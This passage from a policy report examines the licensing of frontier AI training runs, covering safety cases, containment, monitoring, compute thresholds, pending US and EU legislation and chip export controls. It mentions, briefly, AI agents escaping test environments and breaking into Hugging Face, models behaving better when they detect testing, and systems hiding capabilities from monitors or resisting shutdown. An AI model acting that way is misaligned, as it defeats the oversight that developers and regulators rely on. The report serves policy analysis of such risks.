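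The regulator compares the two figures. If the developer had declared only 20 trillion tokens, the formula would give 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the regulator would ask what the other half of the chip time was for. In the application, the developer must also name the site, the owner of the chips and any older model that will supply training data. The developer should describe the planned post-training as well, because otherwise the licence would cover only the first stage of making the model.

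#### Evidence on safety and security

The main document would be the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to development, which includes training. The developer has to explain what could go wrong, why its safeguards would prevent it, and what evidence supports each step, rather than tick off a list of precautions.

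Nobody can test a model before training starts, but some of its properties can be predicted. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said it had used runs with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute to forecast how well the finished model would predict text. For the imagined model, such trial runs would use up to 5 × 10²² FLOP. But OpenAI also said that some abilities remain hard to predict, and the regulator cares more about whether the model could break into a server than about how well it predicts text.

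The safety case therefore depends mostly on the safeguards around the model, which have to hold even if it is more capable than expected. OpenAI's guidelines cover these in three parts:

- *Alignment training*: the developer repairs training tasks that reward cheating, and tracks whether the model recognises when it is in a test.
- *Containment*: the model runs in a sealed environment that other models have tried to break out of, and the developer stores records of its actions in a form that nobody can edit.
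- *Monitoring*: software watches what the model does and alerts a person, and training pauses automatically if nobody responds in time.

OpenAI has since gone further on containment, saying in *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) that frontier training should have no live internet access.

The regulator could require one of RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5. By one estimate, most frontier developers have only just reached SL2, and a foreign government could probably steal a model protected at that level. If the regulator insisted on SL4, which is meant to stop routine state hacking, probably no developer would qualify today, and the licence requirement would amount to a pause on large training runs.

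#### The decision

A regulator could copy two features of OpenAI's internal procedure. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that someone outside the group that wrote the safety case writes a "dissent report" looking for flaws in it, and the training team has to reply. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. A regulator could commission the dissent report from outsiders and hold a veto of its own.

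It could then refuse, approve, or approve with conditions. Reasonable conditions for this run might be a ceiling of 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a test of a saved version of the model every 25 days, and a separate review before reinforcement learning begins. A single approval at the start would come too early to deal with problems that arise during reinforcement learning. In the first stage the model only predicts text, so the main danger is that someone steals it. In reinforcement learning it often acts on computers, and OpenAI's agents began leaving notes for one another at that stage in May 2026.

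#### Checks and suspension

During the run, inspectors would compare the chip records with the declared work, as in the sampling schemes for workload verification. The developer would have to respond to alerts much faster than any inspector could. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety and security teams should pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covers. A licence could set a similar time limit and require the developer to send the regulator a copy of every serious alert.

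Suppose a test after 50 days shows the half-trained model finding ways out of its sealed environment, and the regulator suspends the licence. Pausing the run is technically easy because it can resume from its last saved state, but leaving 145,000 H100s idle costs about $7 million a day. The developer would want a quick appeal and might use the chips for other work in the meantime.

Suspending the run doesn't delete the weights the developer has already saved. Staff could still use them or thieves steal them, so the order would have to specify who may use the half-trained model and for what. The developer would then repair the environment, revise its safety case and ask to continue. Under the draft bill's test of near-term mass injury or $1 billion in damage, this result might well not have been enough to stop the run.

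### What other regulators can measure

Supporters of licensing often point to reactors, aircraft and medicines. In the United States, each of these needs a regulator's permission at more than one stage, and the regulator can compare test results with a known standard.

| | Stages of permission | Example of what the regulator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor | Construction, then operation (or a combined licence) | Whether the metal around the fuel would stay below 1,204°C if the reactor lost its coolant |
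| Airliner | Design, production, and each finished aircraft | Whether the wing holds one and a half times the greatest load expected in service |
| Medicine | Trials on people, then sale | Whether treated patients do better than a comparison group |
| AI training run | None today | Security, containment and test scores, but not the chance of extreme harm |

The last row shows the main weakness of a training licence. A regulator can't fix it by running more tests. As with the sampling of chip records, the regulator needs about 3 ÷ *p* independent tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the true failure rate is no higher than *p*.

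Aviation regulators want a catastrophic failure of an aircraft system to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Testing this directly would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years of flying. Engineers instead calculate the failure rate of the whole from the failure rates of its parts. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

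Nobody can calculate an AI model's failure rate from its parts, because its weights don't have known failure rates. Testers have to run the model and count the failures. The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 affected about one test run in 23,500. To show that a new model caused such an incident less than once in a million runs, testers would need about three million runs without one. Even that would not be enough if the model, unlike an aircraft wing, could tell that it was being tested and behaved better as a result.

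Medicine is the closest comparison, since regulators approve drugs whose workings nobody fully understands. A company that wants to start trials on people sends the US Food and Drug Administration its laboratory and animal results, and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. Doctors usually start with small doses and a few volunteers. A licence could copy this by requiring tests at a tenth of the compute before the full run. But a model that escapes can affect people everywhere, whereas an early drug trial can harm only its participants.

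OpenAI accepts that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. So for some time, a training licence would certify that a developer had taken specific precautions, not that the model was safe.

### Where to set the line

A licensing law needs a rule for which developers must apply. Most proposals and laws use a threshold of training compute. The three American states with frontier AI laws set theirs at 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

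Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) defend this choice in *Training Compute Thresholds*. A developer can estimate compute before the run starts, the figure is easy to calculate, and outsiders can check it. More compute also tends to produce a more capable model, though Heim and Koessler don't claim that compute measures danger. They recommend that regulators use it as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, then rely on tests and other evidence.

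Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, disagreed in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that fixed thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk. If governments use them anyway, she wants the thresholds to change over time and be combined with other measures.

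Both sides therefore reject compute as the only criterion. They disagree about how much harm an inaccurate filter does. The developer of a model that is above the compute threshold but turns out to be harmless has to do some paperwork, whereas a dangerous model below the threshold never undergoes the tests that Heim and Koessler rely on.

A licence threshold based on training compute can exempt a model that is more capable than one it covers. By Epoch AI's estimates, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have covered Grok 4 and exempted GPT-5, which scored slightly higher with about an eighth of the training compute. These estimates are uncertain, and GPT-5 would exceed the threshold if its true compute were about one and a half times the estimate. As training becomes more efficient, more capable models will fall below any fixed threshold.

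Post-training causes another difficulty, because a developer could stop a run at 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and let a different company continue from the published weights. To prevent this, a rule has to count all the compute used to make a model, including compute that someone else supplied. Even then, a small amount of further training can add a dangerous skill to a model that has already passed its tests.

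The count also leaves out inference, even when a model is used heavily. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so the imagined model would use 4 × 10¹² FLOP per token. About 1,200 agents took part in the message exchange before the Hugging Face attack. If that many copies of the model each produced 100 tokens a second for a day, they would use about 4 × 10²² FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of the training compute. A model can also solve harder problems if it spends longer on each one. Toby Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that rapid growth in inference compute could derail regulation based on training thresholds.

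#### Capability, spending and revenue

A threshold based on capability comes closer to what matters. In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national regulation of this kind, as Lehane (2026) writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes Amodei's preferred version, in which a model that reaches a defined level of capability can't advance until there is evidence that it is safe in specific ways. But nobody can measure a model's abilities before it is trained. A regulator could judge the run by the developer's previous model, though a new company doesn't have one.

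OpenAI has suggested a measure that might help with this. In *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI), published on 30 November, it proposes thresholds based on perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gave the right token a probability of 25% every time would have a perplexity of 4, and a lower perplexity means better predictions. Developers can predict a model's perplexity from small runs, so a regulator could use it before training starts, as with compute. Unlike compute, perplexity also reflects improvements in algorithms.

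Perplexity also has serious problems. OpenAI calculated its published perplexity figures with internal code, so outsiders can't check them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity would therefore correct for more efficient training but, like compute, would miss much of what happens after training.

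Rules can apply to companies based on their spending or revenue, rather than to individual models. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, with annual spending on AI research as one possible trigger. Auditors already check company accounts, and a developer can't avoid such a rule by dividing one model's training into stages. The rule also covers risky experiments that no single training run would reveal.

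Anthropic's framework combines the two approaches. According to Baker Botts, it would cover a developer of very large models only if the company also had annual AI revenue above $500 million or annual AI research spending above $1 billion. This leaves a gap, because a start-up without customers could spend $700 million on the imagined run and $200 million on everything else without being covered.

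| Line based on | Known before the run? | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Efficient models, post-training, heavy inference |
| Tests of capability | No, except for earlier models | Abilities that the tests don't cover or the model conceals |
| Perplexity | Approximately | Gains from reasoning and other later training |
| Spending or revenue | Yes | New companies, and small groups that use open weights |

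It is probably most sensible to use compute and spending thresholds to decide who has to notify the regulator, and to set both low, since notifying takes little work. The safeguards a developer needs could then depend on test results from earlier models and from versions saved during the run. Like any rule for large training runs, this would miss small specialised models.

### Do regulators know enough?

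A regulator would have to judge arguments that the world's best specialists find difficult, and most of those specialists work for the companies it would regulate. Mowshowitz asks who would audit a developer's risk report and who would decide whether it was good enough. He can't see how a law could specify the report so that an unwilling company couldn't easily manipulate it.

One reply is that the government can use outside experts. Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes a draft American bill that would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation license independent organisations to audit large developers. Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*. An evaluator that depends on a developer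 for future work may still hesitate to criticise it. In aviation, the American regulator lets manufacturers' own staff do part of the certification work, and investigators criticised how this had worked at Boeing after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people.

Evaluators could also work inside the company, with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised this, but Mowshowitz says neither has fully delivered, partly because they want to protect their trade secrets.

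The objection is strongest against a regulator that claims to know whether a model is safe, and much weaker against one that checks whether the training environment is cut off from the internet, whether anyone could edit the logs, and whether the developer answered the dissent report. Ordinary security engineers can do much of this checking.

### Is approval too slow?

Amodei has complained that AI moves very fast while policy, especially legislation, "moves very slowly", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The American drug regulator takes about a year to review a typical application for a new medicine. If a training licence took that long, an open-weight model would probably match the applicant's planned model before the licence was granted. Even a 90-day wait would cost the imagined developer about $630 million if all its chips stood idle,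 nearly as much as the training run itself.

While waiting for a licence, the developer could use its chips to serve customers or run smaller experiments. It could also apply while it was still building the data centre. Developers have recently chosen delays of this length. Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pre-training from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Amodei also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and would let the responsible agency extend that period.

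A company that chooses to delay a training run can change its mind when a competitor moves ahead. Licensing would remove that option, but the competitor would need a licence too, at least if it were in the same country. OpenAI says its pause in September hurt its competitive position, and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

A deadline for licensing decisions would help, and the drug regulator's 30-day rule for human trials shows how it could work. The law would also have to specify whether a developer may start training if the licensing agency misses the deadline. If the developer may start, an understaffed agency will let risky runs go ahead without reading the applications. If the developer must wait, the agency will delay safe runs too, and every developer will press for more officials or fewer rules.

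## What do laws and bills require as of December 2026?

As of December 2026, no country or American state appears to require a licence before a training run. The developer in the licensing example could start its run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the United States without any regulator's permission. The laws now in force mostly require developers to tell governments about large models, although the European Union can also test a model and take it off the market. Several bills in Congress would go further, but none has passed. The United States does license AI chips, but that system controls where chips go and who can rent them, not what their users train.

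### The right to be told

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to tell the Commerce Department about any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP that they were carrying out or planning. They also had to report how they protected the model's weights and how it performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10²³ FLOP. This lower threshold was a rare attempt to cover specialised tools, but training RoseTTAFold, the protein program discussed earlier, took only about a 270th of that compute. President Trump revoked the order on the day he took office in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the detailed rules for regular reports.

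The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that figure or of learning that it will. Developers usually know their planned compute, so the Commission may hear of a run before it ends, but developers don't have to wait for a reply. They must also test the model, reduce the risks they find, protect the weights and report serious incidents. These duties apply only if the developer puts the model on the European market, so an American company that trained a model and used it only in its own American offices would have none of them.

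Three American states have laws on frontier models, with a threshold ten times as high. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both apply most of their duties only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. Illinois has enacted SB 315, which imposes similar transparency and safety duties. Most rules apply only once a model is released, but California also requires large developers to send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

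| Law | Compute threshold | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ FLOP | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

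The Commission has been able to impose its fines since 2 August 2026. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, a 3% fine would be $1.5 billion. California's maximum fine is about the cost of leaving the chips in the licensing example idle for three and a half hours. A developer could treat that as a minor expense, so the California law's effect depends more on publicity and on what courts and journalists learn from the reports.

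The main federal proposal would set similar duties for the whole country. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and divides these developers by their finances over the previous three years:

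| Developer | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any frontier developer | – | – | Publish a report when releasing a model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety plan, register, and pay for a yearly audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also undergo continuing review by a licensed verifier |

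The start-up from the previous section, which spent $900 million and had no customers, would fall in the first row. It would have to publish a report when it released its model, but would not need a safety plan or an audit. Most violations would cost up to $1 million for each day they lasted, so a developer that ignored one duty for a year could owe $365 million.

The bill's text sets obligations only by compute, revenue and spending, although Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, writes that it would set them according to what a system can do. The Commerce Department would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, taking better algorithms into account, but could only raise them, never lower them. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, developers could reach the same capability with a ninth of the compute after two years, and officials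 would have no power to bring such models under the law. That is a serious flaw if the danger comes from a fixed level of capability.

The bill would also prevent states from enforcing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. Since the election, Trahan has been rewriting the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws, according to a Politico story that Lau and colleagues summarise. The new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes.

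### The right to test

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a model, including its source code, and have outside experts evaluate it. No American agency has a comparable power over frontier models, though two Senate bills would create one.

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the senators who proposed licences for developers in 2023, proposed a less restrictive bill in 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. According to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, the threshold for coverage is 10²⁶ operations, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Developers would have to take part and, if asked, explain the model's architecture and training. Nobody could deploy a covered model without complying, and "deploy" includes releasing the weights of an open model. The bill would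 not stop developers from training any model they chose or using it internally. The text on congress.wiki sets a fine of at least $1 million a day for violations.

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, of July 2026, would send models for testing to the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects American government networks. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that developers would have to give the agency the weights and all the software needed to run the model at least 21 days before release. The NSA would offer advice, which the developer could ignore. The bill doesn't require the tests to finish before release, and it doesn't specify what happens if the NSA and the developer disagree about the results.

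Warner's bill applies to models based on their capability rather than their compute. It covers any model that performs well at tasks that seriously threaten national security or public safety, or that somebody could modify to do so. A board under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would choose the tests. The bill would cover an efficient model like Kimi K2.5 if it was good enough at hacking, though its Chinese developer might not cooperate. But a developer might not know whether the law applied until the model was nearly finished. After a seven-day warning, violators would be fined at least $100,000 a day, a tenth of the minimum in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Handing over the weights also creates a second copy that foreign spies could steal, although the NSA probably guards its secrets better than most AI companies do.

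Testing in the United States is voluntary for now. Executive Order 14409, which Trump issued in June 2026, invites developers to submit models for a cybersecurity review up to 30 days before release. In September he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but nobody can enforce it in court.

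The FRONTIER Act would hand much of the testing to private verifiers, the only organisations that would need a licence under the bill. A verifier would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking the probability of both into account. Nobody can measure the probability of catastrophe well, so two competent verifiers could easily disagree. The bill would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits except over deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. But Commerce could revoke the licence of a verifier that had approved models that turned out to be unsafe, which would give verifiers some reason to be strict even though developers pay them.

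### Approval before release or development

China reviews some AI products before the public can use them. Under its 2023 rules on generative AI, a service that could influence public opinion must go through a security assessment and register its algorithm. The reviews focus heavily on political content. The rules don't amount to a training licence, because they exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in China, but they show that a government can make a fast-moving industry wait for permission to release products.

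The strongest proposal in the United States is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026 and presented on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and require federal approval before anyone deploys an advanced system. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* says the bill is unlikely to pass.

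The ban's scope depends on the definition of superintelligence, which changed during the month. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which some people would say today's best models already do. The announcement of 23 September, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed human performance across *most* domains. Both versions also cover systems able to disempower humanity. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) instead describes the definition as a list of abilities, such as speeding up AI research, breaking into secured systems and continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. GPT-5.6 Sol and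 OpenAI's research model broke into Hugging Face in July, so on that description part of the ban might apply to existing systems.

Law firms' summaries also differ from the sponsors' on what the bill forbids. Crowell & Moring writes that it would bar the release of superintelligence, but Sanders and Casar say it would bar development too. The difference is crucial for training runs, because a ban on release alone would let a company train a dangerous system and keep it on its own servers.

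The penalties would matter even to the largest developers. A person who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a company could face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means forced dissolution. The pause would restrain training more than any other proposal before Congress. Any licensing system would depend on the new agency, which would have to write rules for development and deployment. Campaigners want similar bans elsewhere, and Pinsent Masons reports that the group ControlAI is working with legislators in several countries.

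### The power to stop

The European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power applies to the European market, so the developer could continue training and keep the model for its own use in other countries. A recall also has little effect on an open-weight model.

The emergency order in the FRONTIER Act would reach further. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The harm must be foreseeable and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The Secretary could act on a preliminary judgement, and could skip advance notice if there was no time for it. The latest dates for each step would be:

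| Step | Day |
|---|---|
| Commerce serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once | 0 |
| Developer applies for a hearing | 10 |
| Commerce decides after the hearing | 40 |
| Provisional order ends unless a final order has replaced it | 45 |
| Final order ends unless Commerce makes a fresh finding | 135 |

An order could therefore stop the 100-day run in the licensing example for longer than the run would take. Keeping all 145,000 chips idle for 135 days would cost about $940 million, compared with $700 million for the training. Disobeying would cost up to $10 million a day, not much more than the $7 million a day for idle chips. A developer racing a competitor might pay that, but its executives would probably worry more about the prison sentence of up to ten years for wilful violations.

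The bill would also let Commerce stop a model without first convincing a judge, which Anthropic's draft requires it to do. Courts could not normally review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, and could then overturn the final order only if it was unlawful, arbitrary or an abuse of discretion. Supporters of a strong regulator should like this clearer power to stop a model. They may not have noticed that another clause would narrow it, by making this procedure the *only* way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

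Unless Commerce decided otherwise, an order would also cover any modified version of the model and any model trained afterwards in substantial part on its outputs. This is a sensible response to distillation, but the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and others who knowingly work with them, so a Chinese company that had collected the outputs earlier could still train on them.

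The bill may also leave a gap during training. It defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. In a planned run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the model would not exceed that threshold until two thirds of the way through. The developer could argue that until then no frontier model existed for Commerce to suspend. A court might reject that argument, because the bill expressly covers developers that have only started training and refers to suspending development. Congress could remove the doubt by adding "or is intended to be".

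#### A switch for finished systems

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the narrower *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It covers a system only if both its development used more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices and the company earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year. At $2 an hour for an H100 running at the speed Meta achieved, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. As chips improve, the same money will buy more, so the limit in FLOP would rise without an amendment.

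Under Reps Lieu and Moran's bill, companies would have to be able to stop a system from running, cut off its users and shut it down, and would have 15 days to report serious incidents. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that an incident had occurred. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes this as a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text differs from that description. The Secretary couldn't issue an order over a danger that hadn't yet led to an incident, but could issue one over an incident that hurt nobody, such as a system hiding a capability from its monitors or interfering with an instruction to shut it down. Companies that ignored an order could be fined up to $20 million a day, twice the fine in the FRONTIER Act.

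The bill doesn't mention training. It also might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, because it excludes incidents during structured testing, and the unreleased model that carried out most of the break-in had no customers and so no revenue. Homeland Security could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped the test environment, but the model's lack of revenue could still keep the bill from applying.

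#### A ban on building data centres

In March 2026, Sanders had already proposed stopping the construction of data centres. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed further laws, including one requiring federal approval of AI products before release. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", and any site above 20 megawatts whose racks can receive at least 20 kilowatts or use liquid cooling. A rack like those Meta used for Llama 3 would just meet the 20-kilowatt threshold, because it holds two ordinary H100 servers that together draw about 20.4 kilowatts.

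The bill would give the Secretary of Energy powers to inspect sites, issue subpoenas and refuse future permits. Inspectors would check whether anyone was building, and verify quarterly reports on energy, water, noise, wages and finance. They would have no stated duty to find out what the chips were computing. Existing sites could continue as they are, so the moratorium would not stop anyone from training at New Carlisle. The bill would limit the growth of training runs in the United States, but the limit would take years to make much difference.

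It would also ban exports of chips and computers for AI use to any country without comparable laws. Hardly any country would qualify, because those laws would have to protect household electricity bills and union jobs at data centres. The ban is meant to prevent construction from moving abroad, though countries with their own chipmakers could still build.

### Licences for chips

Export control is the only area of American law where an AI company or its supplier already has to wait for official permission. An American exporter must apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, for a licence to ship advanced AI chips to a restricted country or customer. A company that ships the chips on from a third country may also need a licence. According to Mondaq, BIS considers who is involved and the risk that the chips will reach China or contribute to advanced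 AI or military capabilities.

Export-control penalties are stronger than those in the state AI laws. A civil fine can reach the greater of about $370,000 or twice the value of the violation. Illegally shipping $870 million of chips, enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, could therefore bring a fine of $1.74 billion. Most violations don't require proof of intent. Criminal violations can carry up to 20 years in prison for individuals. But enforcement can be slow. Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed only about a year after handing the case to the Justice Department.

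Governments can make a licensing system stricter or looser over time. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chip exports to much of the world and for sending the weights of the most powerful closed models abroad. The Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

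Almost a year later, on 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released licensing records that showed the public the scale of the approvals. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. If each did as much useful work as one of Meta's H100s, they could carry out about 30 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. Tencent had approval for 150,000 chips, enough for one such run in under three weeks, and Alibaba for 75,000. The Pentagon now classes both companies as Chinese military companies.

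By May the sellers had not delivered any of these chips, and Nvidia says it has since stopped supplying H200s to China. So the licences may have had little effect on Chinese training so far. They still show that within a few months the agency can approve enough hardware for several frontier developers, and that outsiders can't check its reasons. A training licence would carry the same risk if the law didn't require the regulator to publish its decisions.

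The interim rule of 16 November on renting chips abroad comes closer to licensing training. Training a frontier model takes more than the rule's limit of roughly 750 H100s, so in practice a Chinese company needs permission before it can train one on American chips in another country. The licence depends on the customer's nationality and the amount of hardware, and nobody reviews a safety case. An American company can do the same training run in the same country without a licence.

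Congress may tighten the system further. Mondaq describes three bills that the House Foreign Affairs Committee has passed with overwhelming support:

- The *AI OVERWATCH Act* would write the controls on advanced chips into law, so that a president could not relax them alone. A revised version goes further, with a permanent ban on selling China the best chips or letting Chinese users reach them remotely.
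- The *Chip Security Act* would require exported chips to have a way of reporting their location.
- The *MATCH Act* would press allies to adopt the same controls on chipmaking machines, and extend American rules to their companies if they refused.

A permanent ban would leave BIS less room for decisions like the H200 approvals. It would also remove something the United States could offer China in return for limits on training. Reuters reported that Trump and China's leader Xi Jinping agreed at their September 2026 summit to set up a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. The agreement could eventually help the two governments discuss inspections or a common threshold, but it does not restrict training runs.

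### What the elections changed

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The new members take their seats in January 2027, and any bill the old Congress hasn't passed by then lapses. Its sponsors can reintroduce it, but it has to go through the committees again.

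Several sponsors plan to do this. Lieu wants to push his kill-switch bill, and Crowell & Moring reports that Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor of the superintelligence ban, is preparing a bill to prohibit models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards are in place. Employees who deployed unauthorised systems would face criminal penalties. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws, is about to enter the House with proposals for federal safety standards and independent checks.

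Trump can still veto whatever Congress passes, and he has resisted broad federal oversight of AI. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. On these numbers the Democrats would need as many as 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The FRONTIER Act is more likely than a ban to win Republican votes, because Republicans helped write it. However, its two main authors now disagree about how far it should override state law.

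The chip bills have the best chance of passing soon. Senators have put versions of the three bills into their draft of the annual defence bill, which Congress normally passes every December. The House's Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and its Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, support including chip restrictions in the final text.

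## Who would hold the power, and what would such control cost?

Every control on large training runs gives somebody the power to stop other people's computing. Some opponents do not trust governments with that power, some do not trust the leading AI companies with it, and others think too much progress would be lost. These objections partly conflict, because a measure that weakens the companies usually strengthens the state.

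### Chips have more uses than uranium

Controlling AI chips would affect far more people than controlling uranium, although supporters of control often compare the two. Uranium's main uses are weapons and electricity, and once a government has guarded the fuel at a power station, nobody needs to check what people do with the electricity. But the same rack of AI chips can train a model, screen possible drugs or look for bank fraud. An inspector searching for a forbidden job therefore has to learn something about the permitted ones, most of which would be customers' everyday requests.

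In *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that limits on cutting-edge AI could be no more invasive for the average person than limits on nuclear weapons technology, because such AI still takes so many specialised chips. That fairly describes today's largest runs. But they add that a consumer laptop might be enough in ten years if chips and algorithms keep improving, and they want governments to prevent this. Keeping the controls narrow for the public would therefore require strict limits on researchers.

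This objection is much weaker against a licence for the very largest runs. Hospitals and banks rarely need 29,000 linked chips for months, and a regulator can learn how many chips a customer has linked without reading the customer's data.

### A government that can stop any computation

Officials who can cut off computing power could use it against a company that refused a government contract or helped the opposition. They could cite safety as the reason and keep the evidence secret. Advanced AI would make a government that did this more dangerous. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei warns of drone armies that would obey unlawful orders and surveillance systems that could infer every citizen's private thoughts.

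An agency with discretion to license training runs would face the political pressures already seen in US chip policy. Lau and colleagues report that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 during a scandal, and that the board reinstated him 11 days later after President Trump lobbied it directly. Trump's officials decide which chips Nvidia may export. Citing the New York Times, Lau and colleagues also report that Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. House Democrats are now looking into whether Nvidia holdings linked to the Commerce Secretary's family influenced his decisions. None of this proves an abuse of power.

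A government's own projects are even harder to oversee. The European Union's AI Act, for example, exempts AI systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes. A civilian regulator might inspect every company in the country without learning of an intelligence agency's secret training run.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the treaty they want would bind governments too, and point out that states already ban chemical weapons without becoming totalitarian. This is a good defence of a complete ban, which leaves officials little to decide, but a much weaker one of a licensing system, in which officials choose who may go ahead and can exempt themselves.

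### The other meaning of "few actors"

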